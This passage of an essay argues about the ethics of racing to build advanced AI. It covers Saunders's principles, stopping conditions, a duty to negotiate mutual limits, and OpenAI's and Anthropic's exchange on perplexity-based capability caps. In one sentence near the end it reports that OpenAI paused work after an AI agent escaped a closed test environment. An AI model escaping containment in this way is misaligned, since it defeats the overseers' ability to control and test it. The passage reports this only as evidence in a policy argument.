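William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for other people because you think the world is better off if you win than if someone else does. A company could race in this sense while moving more slowly than its competitors, and the careful developer does so almost by definition.

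Saunders thinks nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming, independently reviewed evidence of a net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but ten times might be, if one is confident that the calculation isn't wrong by a factor of ten. In the table's second row, the developer reduces the risk from its rivals by five points and adds three points of its own, a ratio of only about 1.7. For the ratio to reach ten, the developer could add no more than half a point. Requiring a ratio of ten is as strict as setting *w* at 10, but Saunders wants it as a margin for error, so even a consequentialist could accept the rule.

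Saunders also wants a company to write down in advance when it would stop. The conditions include having a large enough lead and its rival becoming less dangerous. His model is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would not get an atomic bomb. Saunders doesn't expect AI companies to stop all work. They could work on products and on making models of a fixed capability more reliable.

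Amodei has named one such condition, saying Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That is narrower than what Saunders asks for, because a race can become unnecessary long before safe AI looks impossible. The size of Anthropic's lead should matter too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race in September 2026 and preparing to sell shares to the public, while boasting of a market worth $30 trillion. Someone can sincerely believe the world needs their company to win, but with that much money at stake, others are entitled to check that belief.

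Any company can use the careful developer's argument. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought they could do better, and the founders of another company may think the same about Anthropic. If each new company joins the race to restrain the others, they may all end up racing more than any of them wanted.

### A duty to seek mutual limits

Negative duties often require action, and a company's duty not to harm people can require it to negotiate. Drivers, for example, have to keep their brakes working, because otherwise they may be unable to avoid running someone over. A developer that endangers people and says it can't safely stop alone is in much the same position. If an agreement would let everyone stop, the developer's excuse holds only while it can't get one, so it has to try. For people who aren't building dangerous AI, such as university researchers, helping to arrange an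 agreement is only a positive duty.

One of Saunders's principles is that a company should seriously attempt alternatives to racing. He argues that negotiation takes few resources compared with racing, and that even if it will probably fail, it is certain to fail if nobody tries.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such an agreement in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's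 control over its future.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just published the company's scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that competitors can learn more about where OpenAI stands from this, but that shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it.

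Anthropic replied within a week. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's equivalent figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that a limit based on perplexity would have drawbacks. The score is taken at the end of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to do things like solve scientific problems and write code. Companies could therefore stay under the limit while using reinforcement learning to make their models more capable.

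Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much this matters, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. A level of capability that was two years away would then be almost four years away. (Ivanov is not sure that the estimate carries over, and companies under a cap would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning.)

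Amodei believes that one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A two-year delay would lose at most about 124 million lives, so a consequentialist should accept it if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 1.5 percentage points. The low end of Amodei's 2023 estimate of that risk was 10%. If two years of safety research halved even that, the risk would fall by five points. So on Amodei's own estimates, one can support a two-year delay without giving any special weight to the duty not to harm people.

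Proposing an agreement isn't enough to fulfil the duty to seek one. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one did not. A company gives up very little by supporting a limit that has no number. OpenAI's pause in September is better evidence of sincerity. Constantin reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

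Amodei partly answers the question of who would check. He has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and wants governments to require the same of other leading companies. He also says that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, and that democratic countries should try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. A company can't do all this alone, so its duty is to make a serious offer and keep to it if the others accept.

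Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. An agreement among today's leading companies could protect them from newcomers. That is a good reason to involve governments and independent evaluators, but it doesn't excuse a company for refusing limits, because a rule that makes a company richer can also make everyone else safer.

If all the other companies refused to stop, the careful developer could still argue that it lowers the total risk. But a developer that says its rivals would race anyway needs to know what they would do if it offered to stop with them. Amodei had already called for a slowdown when Altman and Brockman made their proposal, and both Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had responded favourably, according to Karpf. None of the three could easily claim to be sure that the other two would refuse.
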